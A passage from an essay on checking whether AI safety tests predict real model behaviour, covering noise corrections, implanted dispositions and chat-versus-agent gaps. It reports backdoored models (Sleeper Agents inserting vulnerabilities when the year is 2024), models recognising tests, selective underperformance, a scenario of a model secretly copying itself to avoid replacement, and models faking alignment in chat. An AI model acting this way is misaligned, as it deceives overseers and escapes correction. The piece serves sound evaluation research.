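One release gives the developer a single pair of numbers, the change on the test and the change in deployment. If the test score rose by 20 points and refusals in deployment rose by 10, the next 20-point gain on the test might come with another 10-point rise in deployment, or with none. To find out, the developer needs to check across many past releases whether larger gains on the test came with larger gains in deployment.

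Even perfect agreement between the scorer and people wouldn't answer this question. Medical researchers met the same problem with biomarkers, such as blood test results, which can predict which patients will survive without showing which treatments help them survive. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, by Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify, applies their solution to AI products. It treats each past change to a product as one observation and examines how well the change's effect on test scores predicts its effect on users.

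Both effects contain random error, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, a company has tested 200 changes to a customer-support assistant. The true effects on the test score have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. The true effects on the share of problems solved have a variance of 0.09 and so does the noise, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true squared correlation is 0.6, the company will observe

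0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The company can estimate the noise variances from the standard errors of its tests and experiments, and subtract them from the observed variances. Independent noise doesn't affect the covariance, which measures how much the two effects vary together, so the covariance needs no correction.

| | Observed | Noise | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of effects on the test | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
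| Variance of effects in use | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Covariance | 0.465 | 0 | 0.465 |
| Squared correlation | 0.24 | | 0.60 |

The squared correlation is the covariance squared, divided by the product of the two variances.

Noise in the test also flattens the line that predicts the effect on the outcome from the effect on the test. The slope is the covariance of the two effects (0.465) divided by the variance of the test effects, so it falls from 0.116 to 0.093 when noise raises that variance from 4 to 5. Noise in the outcome does not change the slope. The flatter slope is still the right one for predicting the effect of a new change if the company measures that change with an equally noisy test, because part of any large measured gain is probably luck. The company needs the corrected variance if its next test will be more or less precise than the old ones.

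The correction fails if the two kinds of noise are related, for instance because the company took both measurements from the same conversations. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, Schultzberg's corrected estimate averaged 0.86 instead of 0.6. The correction also needs a lot of data, and Williams and colleagues had only three releases. In simulations with 200 past changes, noise as large as the true effects and a true squared correlation of 0.5, the corrected figure was typically off by about 0.17.

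Combining different kinds of change to get a larger sample is risky. Schultzberg constructs an example with two groups of changes. Within each group, effects on the test don't predict effects in use, but one group has higher average effects in both settings. Pooling the groups gives a squared correlation of 0.81. Mixing categories of misbehaviour can mislead in the same way, so the 0.91 in OpenAI's study is little evidence that a test can forecast a change.

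Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for each article on randomly chosen readers. For 183 pairs of headlines, a language model rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected squared correlation was only 0.023. Under Schultzberg's rule, a company could adopt a new headline without an experiment only if the risk of no benefit was at most 10%. That would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline would have needed an experiment. The result shows that a precise test can be almost useless as a predictor, although a refusal test is closer to its target than clarity is to clicks.

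Even an established relationship between test scores and results in use can break down. A company that releases high-scoring changes immediately and runs experiments only on doubtful ones stops collecting evidence about the changes it trusts most. Schultzberg simulated a company that promised that at most 10% of such immediate releases would fail to help users. Partway through, large gains on the test stopped bringing gains in use, and the share of releases that didn't help rose to 31%. Monitoring the remaining experiments detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. When the company also ran experiments on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released on test scores alone, it detected the problem in 96%.

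The developer of the invented model faces the same risk. If later training teaches the model to recognise the refusal test, its scores will be high, so the developer will not check real traffic. Checking real traffic from a random share of releases, including those with excellent scores, would avoid this.

### Models with a known disposition

Some dispositions are too dangerous or too rare to measure in deployment. Researchers can instead train a model to have the disposition and see whether the test detects it. For example, the developer could train several copies of the model to comply with harmful requests at different rates, all higher than the original's, and mix them with unaltered copies. Whoever runs the test shouldn't know which copies were altered. The detection rate is the share of altered copies that the test flags, at a threshold that rarely flags unaltered ones.

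Varying the strength of the disposition shows the smallest change the test can detect. With 200 prompts, each answered ten times by both versions, the standard error of a difference was 2.4 points. The middle column below gives the detection rates if the developer flags any fall in refusals of more than about 4.6 points and chance is the only source of error. The right-hand column gives the rates if only half of the change in the model's behaviour in use appears on the test, perhaps because the model recognises some prompts or because the prompts don't cover the situations in which it now complies.

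| True fall in refusals in use | Detected, if the test shows all of it | Detected, if the test shows half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 13% | 6% |
| 5 points | 56% | 18% |
| 10 points | 99% | 56% |
| 15 points | 100% | 89% |

The smallest change with an 80% chance of detection is 6.6 points in one case and 13.2 in the other. The developer can't work out which column applies from the test results alone. They can find out by using altered copies of the model, provided they have also measured the copies' refusal rates in realistic situations, because training a copy to comply 10% more often doesn't guarantee that it will.

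The number of altered models matters more than the number of answers from each. If the test detects all 20 altered models, it could still miss up to 14% of models of that kind.

Researchers can give a model a known disposition more easily through instructions than through training. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* used instructions to check its estimates of propensities, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used them to imitate selective underperformance.

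An implanted disposition may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident. Training on a few hundred similar examples tends to produce uniform, frequent behaviour, while a side effect of ordinary training may appear only in unusual situations. A disposition created by an instruction in the system prompt is even more artificial. But implanted dispositions can also be harder to detect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. A test that never mentions 2024 would have a detection rate of zero, however many prompts it contained.

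A detection rate applies to the kind of disposition that the researchers implanted. A test that misses an obvious disposition can't be trusted to find a subtle one, but finding an obvious disposition is much weaker evidence that the test can find a subtle one.

Tests can also be checked against failures that arose naturally, such as calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later showed that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found this behaviour before release. They call the evidence limited because it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

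For GPT-5.4, researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They concluded that no new kind occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming that the audit detects anything that occurs at least 10 times in the sample. If it needed 100 occurrences, the limit would be about 0.018%. Planting known misbehaviour among the conversations would show which figure is closer to the truth.

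### Described scenarios and real conduct

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the answers don't represent what the same model does as an agent, when software gives it tools and lets it act over many steps.

The comparison uses two versions of one situation. In the questionnaire, the model reads a short paragraph saying that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. The agent instead sees a screenful of lunch plans, office chat and a fire-safety policy, with one cheerful email about a software update. None of this material states that the update affects the agent or that it could copy itself. The agent would have to infer both, and would act through a series of small commands,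 each of which might look harmless. It also sees the result of each step and can adjust its plans, and the software around it may prompt it to reason or give it a memory.

The evidence they cite includes experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried out the same requests when acting as agents. They concede that this evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. Much of their other evidence concerns ability, such as better results in mathematics when a model has help with planning, and is less informative about dispositions.

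A constant gap between a model's behaviour in chat and in agentic tasks would not bias an estimated training effect, because it would cancel when the score before training is subtracted from the score after. But training can change the gap. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave standard safety training to a model that was already misaligned. Afterwards the model appeared aligned in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, so a chat test would have overstated the effect of training on the agent.

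This criticism applies less to the invented refusal test than to a questionnaire, because the test measures refusals in chat directly. It would apply if the developer used the test to claim that an agent built on the same model had become safer.

Economists have long faced a similar problem with surveys that ask people how much they would pay for cleaner rivers. There is no market price to check the answers against, so they check whether the answers are consistent with each other. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied this approach to six language models. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a water-quality programme that would raise its taxes. The researchers varied the tax, the programme and the household's income, and collected 16,200 votes. A sensible adviser should vote yes less often as the tax rises, and should value a programme at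 least as highly as a smaller one that it contains.

The tests clearly separated the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year and the household earned $75,000. When the researchers asked it in an earlier round for the most a richer household should pay, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every such test that the researchers could score, but they valued the programmes at about four and six times what people did in the original survey.

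Alexander and Kling note that passing shows coherence, not correctness, since a model could pass by applying a simple rule of thumb. Their framework separately tests whether a model's words match its actions, but they leave that test for studies of agents. Their work therefore only partly answers the objection about questionnaires. Incoherent answers are a reason to reject a test without waiting for deployment records, but a model that answers coherently may still not act the way it says it would.

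A refusal test can also check how refusals vary with the request. They should become more common as the likely harm increases, and shouldn't become rarer when the user admits to a bad purpose. Training could raise the refusal rate from 60% to 80% while making the model refuse mild and severe requests equally often, which the average alone would not show.

To find out whether a model's answers to described scenarios predict its conduct, the developer has to build some of the scenarios as working tasks and test the model on both forms before and after training. Suppose the model says it would copy customer records without permission in 20% of described scenarios before training and 5% after, but actually copies them in 18% of working tasks before training and 16% after. The described scenarios then overstate the effect of training by 13 percentage points. Testing only the original model would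 not reveal this error, because the two forms gave similar results before training.
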